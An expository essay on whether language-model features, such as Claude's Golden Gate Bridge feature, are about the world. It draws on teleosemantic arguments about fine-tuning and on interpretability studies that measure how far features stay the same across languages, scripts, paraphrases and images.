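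In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, and then cuts the cable and answers them itself. Coconuts influenced the messages it learned from, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the fact that the octopus has never come across a coconut can't settle whether its own messages about coconuts are meaningless. They separate how a state came to be about something, which may involve other people, from whether it would still be about that thing if nobody interpreted it.

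### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Companies usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the company trains the model further, or fine-tunes it, to give answers that meet standards such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

Suppose the model sometimes says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and sometimes 1927. A human rater marks 1937 as the better answer, and training adjusts the weights to make it more likely. Internal states that helped produce that answer tend to survive the adjustment. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the standard of success here depends on the world, because the answer is right due to something that happened in San Francisco. The model then has the further function of describing things accurately, and predicting tokens is only its means of doing so, much as a frog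 catches insects by responding to patterns on its retina.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states are about things. Fine-tuning, he says, isn't why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because many simple animals have states that are about things, and a complex system might produce impressive results without having any such states.

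That answers Grindrod, but the bridge feature probably existed before fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning can only have kept it. The argument can survive this, since natural selection also maintains existing traits, for example by weeding out animals whose eyesight has got worse. But someone would have to show that fine-tuning maintained the bridge feature in a similar way. One rough test would be to switch the feature off and see whether raters approve of fewer of the model's answers about the bridge. If their ratings didn't change, it would be hard to argue that fine-tuning had kept the feature because it made the answers more accurate.

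Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose settings engineers also tune until it does its job. Perhaps it doesn't differ much. Coelho Mollo and Millière say repeatedly that a system can have states with content and no understanding, so they could accept simple controllers as a limiting case. Burge couldn't accept them, because he thinks such devices only register information.

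### Prediction without fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough. Their evidence comes from models trained on board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip the opposing discs they trap. They could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to change a square, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

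Othello also has a kind of invariance. A game that opens d3, c3, c4 and one that opens c4, c3, d3 reach the same position, with black discs on d3, c4, d4, e4 and d5 and white discs on c3 and e5. A model that tracks the board can treat the two openings alike, and training may favour this because the board determines which moves are legal next.

The Othello case is very different from the bridge case. In Othello, the list of moves fixes the position completely, so a sceptic can say that the position is just a complicated property of the list. No prompt fixes the colour of a bridge in that way. The Othello games also always followed the rules, while people who write about bridges make mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit the argument to domains where tracking the source of the data is the most efficient way to predict it.

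A match between a model's activations and the layout of the world isn't enough to give the activations content, since some mapping can be found between almost any two structures. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the match gives them content only if the model exploits it and this explains how the model succeeds at its task. The article concludes that some text-only models may well meet this condition, but that whether they do is an empirical question.

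A prompt can also set a task of this kind. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, the prompt gave models a few colour words with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, and the models then had to give the numbers for new words. The right numbers for "cyan" depend on what colour cyan is. But the weights don't change while a model processes a prompt, so it is hard to see what selection could have kept.

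### Why images are neither necessary nor sufficient

If fine-tuning for accuracy can connect a text-only model's features to the world, images aren't necessary for that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images aren't sufficient either, because a new kind of input doesn't add a new standard of success. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions. They see no obvious pressure on its internal states to track anything beyond what the matching required.

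Other systems attach an image encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The language model may already have features about things, but attaching the encoder adds nothing to their content. The same is true of SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction down into steps for a robot and never learns from whether the robot succeeds. By contrast, newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are trained on a combination of images, language and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help the system bring about a certain result in the world.

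They seem to hold CLIP to a stricter standard than Othello-GPT. A photograph of the bridge and its caption belong together because both come from the bridge, so tracking the bridge could be an efficient way to match them, just as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves. If training on prediction can select for tracking the source of the data, it isn't clear why training on matching can't.

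Images may also improve a representation that a model could have had without them. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on both pictures of the board and lists of moves. It predicted moves better than models with only one kind of input, and its internal representations were more robust to irrelevant changes.

### Word statistics and human beliefs

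*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same teleosemantic standard but reaches a different result. It argues that current models have serious and neglected difficulty with the selection-history condition. According to the paper, a pre-trained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics (which expressions tend to appear together), and fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of the model's answers.

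The rater who preferred 1937 shows why someone might think so. During pre-training, the model does better only when it gives a higher probability to the next token, and the date the bridge opened affects this only by affecting what people wrote. Fine-tuning instead uses a reward that depends on what the rater thinks. If every rater were convinced that the bridge opened in 1927, the same procedure would teach the model to say 1927.

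*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise observes that truths about the world reach a language model only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, uses this point to challenge teleosemantics itself. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, whose internal states evolution selected because they helped the animals feed and flee. A language model's training selects for acceptable language, and Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows its connection to the world from human raters.

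Suppose that raters judge 1,000 answers during fine-tuning and get 50 of them wrong. A state that tracks the facts earns approval 950 times, while a state that tracks the raters' opinions earns it all 1,000 times. Tracking the facts could still be the state's function, because a state can have a function without performing it every time. But training favoured tracking the raters' opinions by a small margin.

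Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that if the company checks the raters' work and drops those who keep approving false answers, it is selecting raters for accuracy and using their opinions only as a means of getting at the facts. For some tasks, a company can also train a model without using opinions, for instance by rewarding it when the code it writes passes a test. That would support their case for features that represent errors in code, but it would help less with features that represent bridges, because few automatic tests involve observing one.

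"Representing human beliefs" can also mean two things. A feature could represent the fact that people believe the bridge opened in 1937, which would make it about people, or it could take over the content of their belief, which is about the bridge. If the raters all wrongly believed that the bridge opened in 1927, a model that output 1927 would be correct on the first reading, since that is what people think, but mistaken on the second. Cojocariu's word "borrows" fits the second reading, and so does Coelho Mollo and Millière's comparison with uranium. On that reading, features that fine-tuning has directed towards human beliefs could still be about bridges, but only because the beliefs themselves were already about bridges.

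*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things without its states being directed at the world. So the paper doesn't treat its result as a reason to think less of what models can do.

### Two histories with the same result

As Balthazar points out against Schulte, a capacity for constancy counts only if animals were using it while selection took place, so invariance alone is not enough here.

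A species might be able to recognise a surface colour under many kinds of light even though its ancestors always lived under one kind. Natural selection preserved the ancestors' visual system in conditions where each colour always produced the same pattern of light at the eye. If the light later begins to vary, the descendants will still recognise the colour, but their history gives no reason to say that the visual state is about the colour rather than the pattern. Balthazar calls this kind of history an invariant proximal history. In a variant proximal history, the ancestors lived under changing light and relied on this ability, so they recognised the same colour from different patterns.

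Balthazar considers this a minor complaint and thinks Schulte could amend his theory or accept the odd result. The complaint matters more for language models, because researchers usually test a feature's invariance after training.

Suppose two text-only models each have a feature that responds to passages about the bridge, equally strongly in Portuguese and in Galician, a closely related language. One model learned from text in many languages, including both Portuguese and Galician. The other learned only from Portuguese and can handle Galician because the two languages are so similar. The table shows what was present every time the feature helped each model during training.

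| What the feature might be about | Portuguese-only model | Many-language model |
|---|---|---|
| One particular wording | not always there | not always there |
| A Portuguese passage about the bridge | always there | not always there |
| A passage about the bridge in some language | always there | always there |
| The bridge, as a distant cause of the passage | always there | always there |

Measuring only how the finished models respond would reveal no difference between the two features, but their histories differ in the second row. The many-language model's training gives grounds for denying that its feature is about Portuguese passages, while the Portuguese-only model's training gives none, even though its feature now fires on Galician passages.

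Neither history distinguishes between the last two rows, because a text-only model benefits from the feature only when its input includes text about the bridge. If the model were also trained on photographs, the benefit would no longer be limited to text, but the feature's content could still be "a passage or a picture".

### Economy, prediction and truth

One reason for a model to share features between languages is to save space. Suppose a model has to learn ten facts about each of 100 landmarks in 50 languages. Storing every fact separately in each language would take 50,000 associations. Connecting each landmark's 50 names to one feature, and attaching the ten facts to that feature, would take 5,000 connections for the names and 1,000 for the facts, plus whatever the model uses to put the facts into each language. Pre-training doesn't reward this saving directly, but a model has a limited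 number of weights and can use the ones it saves to predict other things. The saving is the same whether the shared feature stands for a landmark or a topic, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Prediction itself rewards agreement with what people write. Imagine that 80 of every 100 passages on the subject claim that painters repaint the whole bridge every year, that the other 20 correctly deny it, and that nothing earlier in a passage shows which it will do. If the model gives the claim a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

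$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is smallest when $q = 0.8$, where it is about 0.50. A model that gave the false claim a probability of only 0.01 would have an average penalty of about 3.69, so pre-training would push it back towards the popular error.

The facts can still help a model predict text. An engineer's report is more likely than a tourist's blog to be right about the painting, so a model could do better by keeping track of both the facts and the sort of writer who knows them. Whether it will do so depends on how often the difference affects the next token. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study when training favours structure that tracks the world and when it favours only the distinctions needed for prediction.

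Fine-tuning is the stage that rewards truth, but by then the model has already learned many of its shared features. A feature might therefore work across languages because sharing it saves capacity and helps prediction, while any content it has about the bridge comes from the smaller changes made during fine-tuning. Its invariance would then be real and useful, but would not be the source of its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models may have contents that don't match human concepts at all, since their training and standards of success are so unlike ours. The bridge feature may be about something that neither "the bridge" nor "text about the bridge" quite describes.

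### The same weights without the history

Many people find it hard to believe that what a state is about now could depend on how it arose. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate would talk and act just like the original, but if history fixes content, its thoughts would at first be about nothing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for language models. An untrained model is given random weights that, by an extraordinary coincidence, are identical to those of a fully trained one. The two would give the same answers to every question, and researchers would find the same bridge feature in both, with the same invariance and effects. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's feature would be about anything. In a variation, a model has only been pre-trained but happens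 to end up with the weights of a fine-tuned one. Its features would have only the content that pre-training can give them.

They defend this by returning to the standard of error. The present weights explain why a model outputs 1927, but they don't make that answer a mistake. The accidental model's answer is a mistake only if we read it as a claim about the bridge, and we could read it the same way if ants happened to trace "1927" in the sand. In the trained model, the state that led to the answer was there to help produce accurate answers, and this time it failed.

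The reply is good if we need content to explain success and failure, but less convincing if we want it to explain what a model will do next, because the two models are exactly alike for that purpose. Someone who wants to explain content without history still has to say what makes an answer wrong, and could appeal to the norms people now apply when they use the model. Ruyant does this and concludes that models represent appropriate text.

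The historical view's consequences are also less troubling than they look. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea would say that Davidson's duplicate had no settled contents when it was created, but would begin to acquire them once it started to learn from its successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the accidental model's states functions. The view also doesn't create a problem for the ordinary copies of a model that run on a company's servers. Nobody trained those copies individually, but they have their weights because training shaped the original, much as a newborn animal's heart has a function because of what its ancestors' hearts did.

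## How far features stay the same across languages, spellings and paraphrases

All three answers assume that a feature can respond in the same way to many surface forms. Since 2025, several groups have gone beyond hand-picked examples and measured how often features respond alike to translations, respellings and rewordings. Some have also tested whether the features have the same effects. Invariance is a matter of degree, strong in the middle layers of some models and much weaker for rare scripts.

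### Measuring what two texts share

The simplest method is to give a model a text and its translation and count the features that both activate. If $A$ is the set of features active on one text and $B$ the set active on the other, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the measure that Brinkmann and colleagues used for grammatical features.

Suppose an English paragraph about a flood activates 10 features and its French translation activates 12, with 8 in common. Then 14 features are active on at least one of the texts, and the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. Some features, such as those for commas, activate on almost any text, so this figure needs a baseline. If a French paragraph about tax law activates 9 features and shares 3 with the English paragraph, their overlap is 3/16, or 0.19. The difference between 0.57 and 0.19 roughly measures how much of the flood paragraphs'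 overlap comes from their shared content.

An overlap of 0.57 doesn't show whether any particular feature fired on both texts. A feature for floods could be one of the six that fired on only one of them. The measure also doesn't account for how strongly each feature fires or how it affects the output.

To test whether a feature has the same effect across languages, researchers might suppress it while the model processes French, or set it to the value it had on an English text, and then see whether the output changes as it would in English. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends first identifying what varies between the texts, such as script or meaning, and finally checking whether a matched feature keeps its predicted effect across languages.

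### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found its features with a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate some of the model's calculations instead of rebuilding its activations.

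The model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, some early features respond to the size aspect of "small", while others register which language the text is in. Around the middle of the model, antonym features become active at the end of the prompt. They change which earlier tokens the attention mechanism draws on, which activates features that promote words for "large". The language features help select the English, French or Chinese word.

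Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing one part at a time. When they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt was in. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. For the synonym edit, they had to set the features unnaturally high, at six times their activation on the original prompt, although the edit began to work at about four times in all three languages.

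The groups that Lindsey and colleagues treat as multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three calculations.

The swaps are good evidence that these features have the same effect across languages, as well as activating in each of them, because features taken from English text worked as expected in French and Chinese. But "large" is the right answer because of what the words mean, and it would still be right if nothing in the world were small. The experiment therefore fits the textual-category view at least as well as the view that features represent things.

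To measure how often languages share features, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then computed the feature overlap at each layer, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. This makes sense because the first layers have to assemble words from particular tokens and the last ones have to choose particular tokens. Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs without a common alphabet.

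This comparison suggests that training produces shared features for more than one reason. Sharing saves space, but a larger model has less need to save it. If that were the only reason, we would expect Haiku to share less than the smaller model. A shared feature probably also lets a model use what it has learned from English text when it predicts Chinese text. That benefit would be the same whether the feature stood for a thing or a topic, so the result doesn't favour any of the three answers.

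English has a special role in Haiku, but the model doesn't simply translate everything into English. Its multilingual features for "large" tend to promote the English word more strongly and directly than words in other languages, which depend more on extra language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. This finding is about how features connect to words and doesn't settle what the features represent.

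The method gives Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are among the successes. It also can't explain how the antonym features change the model's attention, which is a crucial step in this case.

### Models trained without English

Shared features might exist only because English dominates the training text. A feature for bridges would then really be a feature for the English word "bridge", which the model reaches from other languages by a kind of translation. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million weights, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90 to 20 per cent. They trained another model on equal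 amounts of the other four languages and no English.

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted how many short passages it fired on in each language, using equal numbers of passages from all five. They then measured how evenly its firings were spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the proportion of the feature's firings that were in language $l$. A feature that fires only on Arabic scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1. A feature that fires equally often in English and French but never in the other three scores $\ln 2/\ln 5$, about 0.43.

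In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English, or on having any dominant language. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also showed the pattern, but some smaller models with four layers did not.

In the last layers, a few features fire on at least half of all tokens in one language, and these largely determine which language the model writes. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added the corresponding features for another. The right word in the new language then rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but it usually became the top choice only after further changes.

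The evenness measure shows whether a feature fires in many languages, not whether it fires on the same subject in each, so even a comma feature could score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced the features behind particular predictions, such as the next word after "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". They found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers, but the features behind determiners, such as "the", were largely specific to one language.

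Some features seem to be about words. In one model, features linked the Arabic word "qalb", meaning "heart", to its older sense of change or transformation. Hearts and transformations have little in common outside language, so these features probably reflect the word's history. This favours the view that these features, at least, represent textual categories.

The wider result rules out English text as what the feature represents, but it doesn't settle whether the feature represents the bridge or "passages about the bridge in some language". We learn more from it about training history, because Harrasse and colleagues chose the training mixtures, so we know that a shared feature could have helped their models with several languages during training. As with the imaginary model trained on both Portuguese and Galician, this is a reason to deny that the feature is about text in one language.

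These models also developed features shared across languages without anyone rewarding them for accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for content about the world relies on such rewards, so it doesn't apply to these features, however many languages they cover. This supports the third answer's claim that invariance and content can have different origins. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, though, and larger models may have mechanisms these lack.

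### Active in six languages but not interchangeable

A feature that is active in two languages may not do the same job in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five open models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They gave each model the same 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only those it solved in all six.

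Bogdanov and Huang used sparse autoencoders that allow at most 128 features to be active at a time. They took a model's German and Russian solutions to the same problem and found the features that were active at corresponding points in both. They then reran the German solution with those features set to their Russian strengths. This changed how strongly the features were active, but not which ones were active. If a given strength meant the same thing in both languages, the model's next prediction should hardly have changed.

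They recorded how often the most likely next token changed. They also measured how far the probabilities of all the possible next tokens moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the swap and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Bogdanov and Huang subtracted the disruption caused by same-language swaps, then divided by the number of features swapped to get an average disruption per feature. The table gives the range across layers for four of the models.

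| Model | Features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the top prediction | Disruption per swapped feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% | 0.009–0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–51% | 13–38% | 0.005–0.017 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12–62% | 17–36% | 0.008–0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 0.004–0.018 |

High sharing between languages did not reliably mean that features were interchangeable. Gemma shares almost all its features between languages, but swapping their strengths often changed what it would write next. A swap in Llama involved only about 5 to 8 features, compared with more than 110 in Gemma, so the third column doesn't show that Llama's features are more interchangeable. The last column allows for this difference, and the two models' ranges in it largely overlap.

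Part of Gemma's overlap seems to arise because its features are not very selective. Bogdanov and Huang swapped in feature strengths from a solution to a *different* problem, which should do more damage than using a solution to the same problem if the shared features carry information about the problem. In the Gemma layer they tested with an ordinary autoencoder, the damage was about the same, and about 90 per cent of the features were active on both texts whether or not the problems were the same.

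The features most consistently shared across languages responded to things like the punctuation at the end of an answer, the verb that introduces an answer, and the steps of an argument. These are parts of a text, so they are limited evidence that features represent textual categories. Features for the things mentioned in the problems might behave differently.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, with an added reward for finding similar features when the model solves the same problem in different languages. The reward raised the measured similarity at nearly every layer, but its effect on whether the features were interchangeable varied by model. They became more interchangeable at all 25 layers of the two Qwen models, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi-3-mini, and none of the 16 in Gemma. The choice of training method can therefore make features look more invariant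 without making them more interchangeable.

An important weakness of the test is that each model wrote only one solution to each problem in each language, so we don't know how disruptive it would be to swap strengths between two differently worded *English* solutions. Some of what looks like a difference between languages may be a difference in wording. Bogdanov and Huang also tested only maths problems and relatively small models.

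### Why the effects matter

A feature that is active in two languages but has different effects in each is weak evidence of anything like perceptual constancy. If the same cells in a frog fired whether an insect's retinal image was small or large, but made the frog snap at one and flee from the other, we would doubt that the cells represented "small insect" both times.

Activation can show that a feature carries the same information in two languages, but the system must also use the feature for it to be a representation. Suppose raising a feature's value makes "orange" more likely in an English text about the bridge, but in a Portuguese text it only makes "ponte", the word for "bridge", more likely. The feature seems to supply a fact about the bridge in English but help choose a noun in Portuguese. It would activate the same way in both languages, but saying that it represents the bridge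 wouldn't explain both effects.

A feature has to make the same contribution to the answer in each language, but it can promote different tokens. A feature for "large", for example, should promote "large" in English and "grand" in French. The swaps in Haiku meet this standard.

A difference in effect is not conclusive either, because later layers may cause it. A feature could have the same content in English and Chinese but a weaker effect in Chinese because the model is worse at producing Chinese words. Even a perfectly consistent effect wouldn't show whether a feature is about the bridge or only about the topic of the bridge.

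### Right in English and wrong in Italian

A model can also have a shared internal state but fail to activate it when it should. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied questions that require a model to combine two facts. One was about the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

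Sun and colleagues traced both answers through individual neurons and attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One attention head drew on a group of neurons for America in English, but on a group for Canada in Italian. When they amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons just as strongly, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the model stores the fact in a form that all the languages share, and that misdirected attention keeps it from using the fact in Italian.

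To test this, they retrained only the 40 most important attention heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy on Japanese questions rose from 10 to 20 per cent. It also rose in the seven other languages, by an average of about 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that the languages share some mechanisms. But accuracy was only 27 per cent in English and 22 per cent in Italian. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so misdirected attention may explain only some of the failures.

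The America neurons pass the test of effect here, since activating them leads to "Washington" in Italian. But constancy also requires the system to reach the right state from different inputs, and it reached the wrong one when the question was in Italian.

If the neurons represent countries, the error means that the model misrepresented which country Faris belongs to. But they could instead represent topics, in which case the model selected the wrong topic for the rest of the sentence. The findings of Sun and colleagues are compatible with both explanations.

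### One language in two scripts

Translation changes vocabulary, grammar and often script at once. In Serbian, the script can be changed alone, because people write the language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026) used this in *One Language, Two Scripts* to test Google's Gemma 3 models, which split the two scripts into completely different tokens.

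Across 30 sentences, the average overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. A paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of about 0.54 with the original, so changing the script, which changes every token, made slightly less difference than changing the wording. The larger models were more invariant and more selective. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between the two versions of the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

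A follow-up, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences, added Russian, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. These are the average overlaps across the layers of the largest Gemma 3 model:

| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | an English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
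| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the subject | an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Individual features can be quite unreliable, which these averages don't show. Karne selected features whose automatically written labels described a subject and that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, so all of them had passed one test of invariance. The follow-up checked whether they also fired on other versions of the same sentence.

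In the deepest layer tested, the features missed 7 per cent of English paraphrases, 15 per cent of the original Russian sentences, 26 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35 per cent of those in Cyrillic. In the earliest layer tested, all four rates were between 15 and 21 per cent. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The comparison is somewhat biased against Serbian because Karne chose the features for their responses to English and Russian, but this bias can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts.

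The miss rates increase as the form of text becomes rarer. In recent large crawls, English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of web pages, Russian of 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian of less than 0.3 per cent. Serbian text online seems to use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. Human constancies also fail in some conditions. Cars can look like toys from the top of a tall building, for example, but that failure depends on how far away the cars are, whereas nothing about skiers explains why a feature should miss mentions of them in Cyrillic.

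This pattern fits the third answer's emphasis on history, since training included fewer opportunities to adjust the model's features to rare forms. It doesn't show whether the feature is about athletes or about text on athletes, because the sentence it failed to activate on was about an athlete either way.

The model may also have represented the subject even when the expected feature didn't fire. A more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may have fired instead. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, so the expected feature could also have been active on the word for "skier" but inactive by the end.

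Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have found that features often change when the script does. They wrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and compared the neurons and features most closely associated with each version. The overlap between the Latin-letter version and the normal script was usually below 0.3, and its overlap with English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of a sentence often made less difference, with overlaps above 0.7 for several languages that have distinctive scripts.

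These results conflict less than they seem to. Verma and colleagues studied only neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, and script is a good way to recognise Hindi. Their result is therefore weak evidence about features for subjects such as bridges. Another possible reason for the difference is that Hindi in Latin letters is rarer in training text than either form of Serbian. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the models, the neurons and features that affected the output most were those that stayed the same when the surface form changed. This suggests that models use invariance, but it doesn't show what the invariant features represent.

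### Misspelling, rewording and truth

Models seem to correct some misspellings at an early stage. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies "typo neurons" in Google's Gemma 2 models by comparing their activity on clean and misspelt text. When a typo did not harm the model's prediction, more of these neurons were active in the early-middle layers. This is only a correlation. But if the neurons help restore the intended word, later features may stay the same across misspellings simply because earlier layers have already corrected them. Such stability would concern words and would not favour any of the three answers.

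Truth is a more interesting test than spelling, because whether a statement is true usually depends on more than the text. Researchers can train probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such probes work in ten models when the statements contain typos or stray punctuation, have an unusual word order, or appear in French or Spanish.

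Haller and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the alterations made the text less probable according to the model. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations, not just that a probe had learned one style of writing.

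The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly. Translation lowered the scores more than the other changes would suggest, since it did not make the text measurably less probable. Mistakes by the translation program may explain some of this. The decline also varied greatly between models. It was steepest in the largest one, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B.

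Typos and translation don't change whether a statement is true, so the results of Haller and colleagues suggest that the probes rely partly on how closely a statement resembles familiar text. This gives only limited support to the textual-category answer for these probes, because a state that did represent truth could also become less reliable when the text was harder to process.

A probe can do even worse when the wording changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. On questions in their original wording, its AUC was at least 0.9997 in all five models. The study then reworded 106 questions not used to find the direction by replacing words, restructuring sentences, and translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52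 and 0.59, little better than guessing. The direction depends so heavily on wording that it doesn't seem to stand for even a class of texts with similar meanings, so it supports neither the first answer nor the second.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result for a probe that detects whether an answer is correct. After training on answers in their original wording, the probe reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions outside its training set. But the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" and left the rest of the answer unchanged, so the test couldn't show whether the probe would still work on the same answer in different words.

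## What responses to images and drawings in text add

The bridge feature responds to photographs and to many languages, and its response to photographs looks like better evidence that it represents the bridge. How much better depends on how selective the feature is and how the model learned to connect pictures with names.

### One model and three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. In the smallest, a feature for popular tourist attractions responds to the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. A feature in a smaller autoencoder tends to split into several in a larger one. San Francisco has one feature in the smallest, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

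A feature's selectivity therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers set the autoencoder to learn. Both descriptions can be right, since the bridge is a tourist attraction, but it is risky to infer a model's own categories from a single autoencoder. A missing feature is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

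The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in each of six languages (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), even with any English in brackets deleted. That is impressive, although the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about the easiest test one could choose.

The photographs are a harder test because these autoencoders were trained only on text. An autoencoder trained on both text and images might itself have linked the bridge's name to its picture, since one shared feature is more efficient than two. Here the link must already have been present in Sonnet. Sonnet accepts images as input, so this result doesn't show whether a text-only model would recognise the bridge.

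Some features respond to pictures that share a theme with the text rather than an object. One responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and also to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery that conceals a USB drive. The shared theme is something like secret access. If photographs can have themes, a defender of the textual-category answer can fairly easily widen "passages about the bridge" to "passages and pictures about the bridge".

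Templeton and colleagues also tested the features' effects by changing their values. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. However, a feature for the topic of the bridge could have the same effects, and both values are far higher than any that occur normally.

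### Weak activations

Claude 3 Opus graded the features' selectivity from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for a label that cleanly fitted the activating words. The bridge feature's strong activations scored very well. The feature also activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

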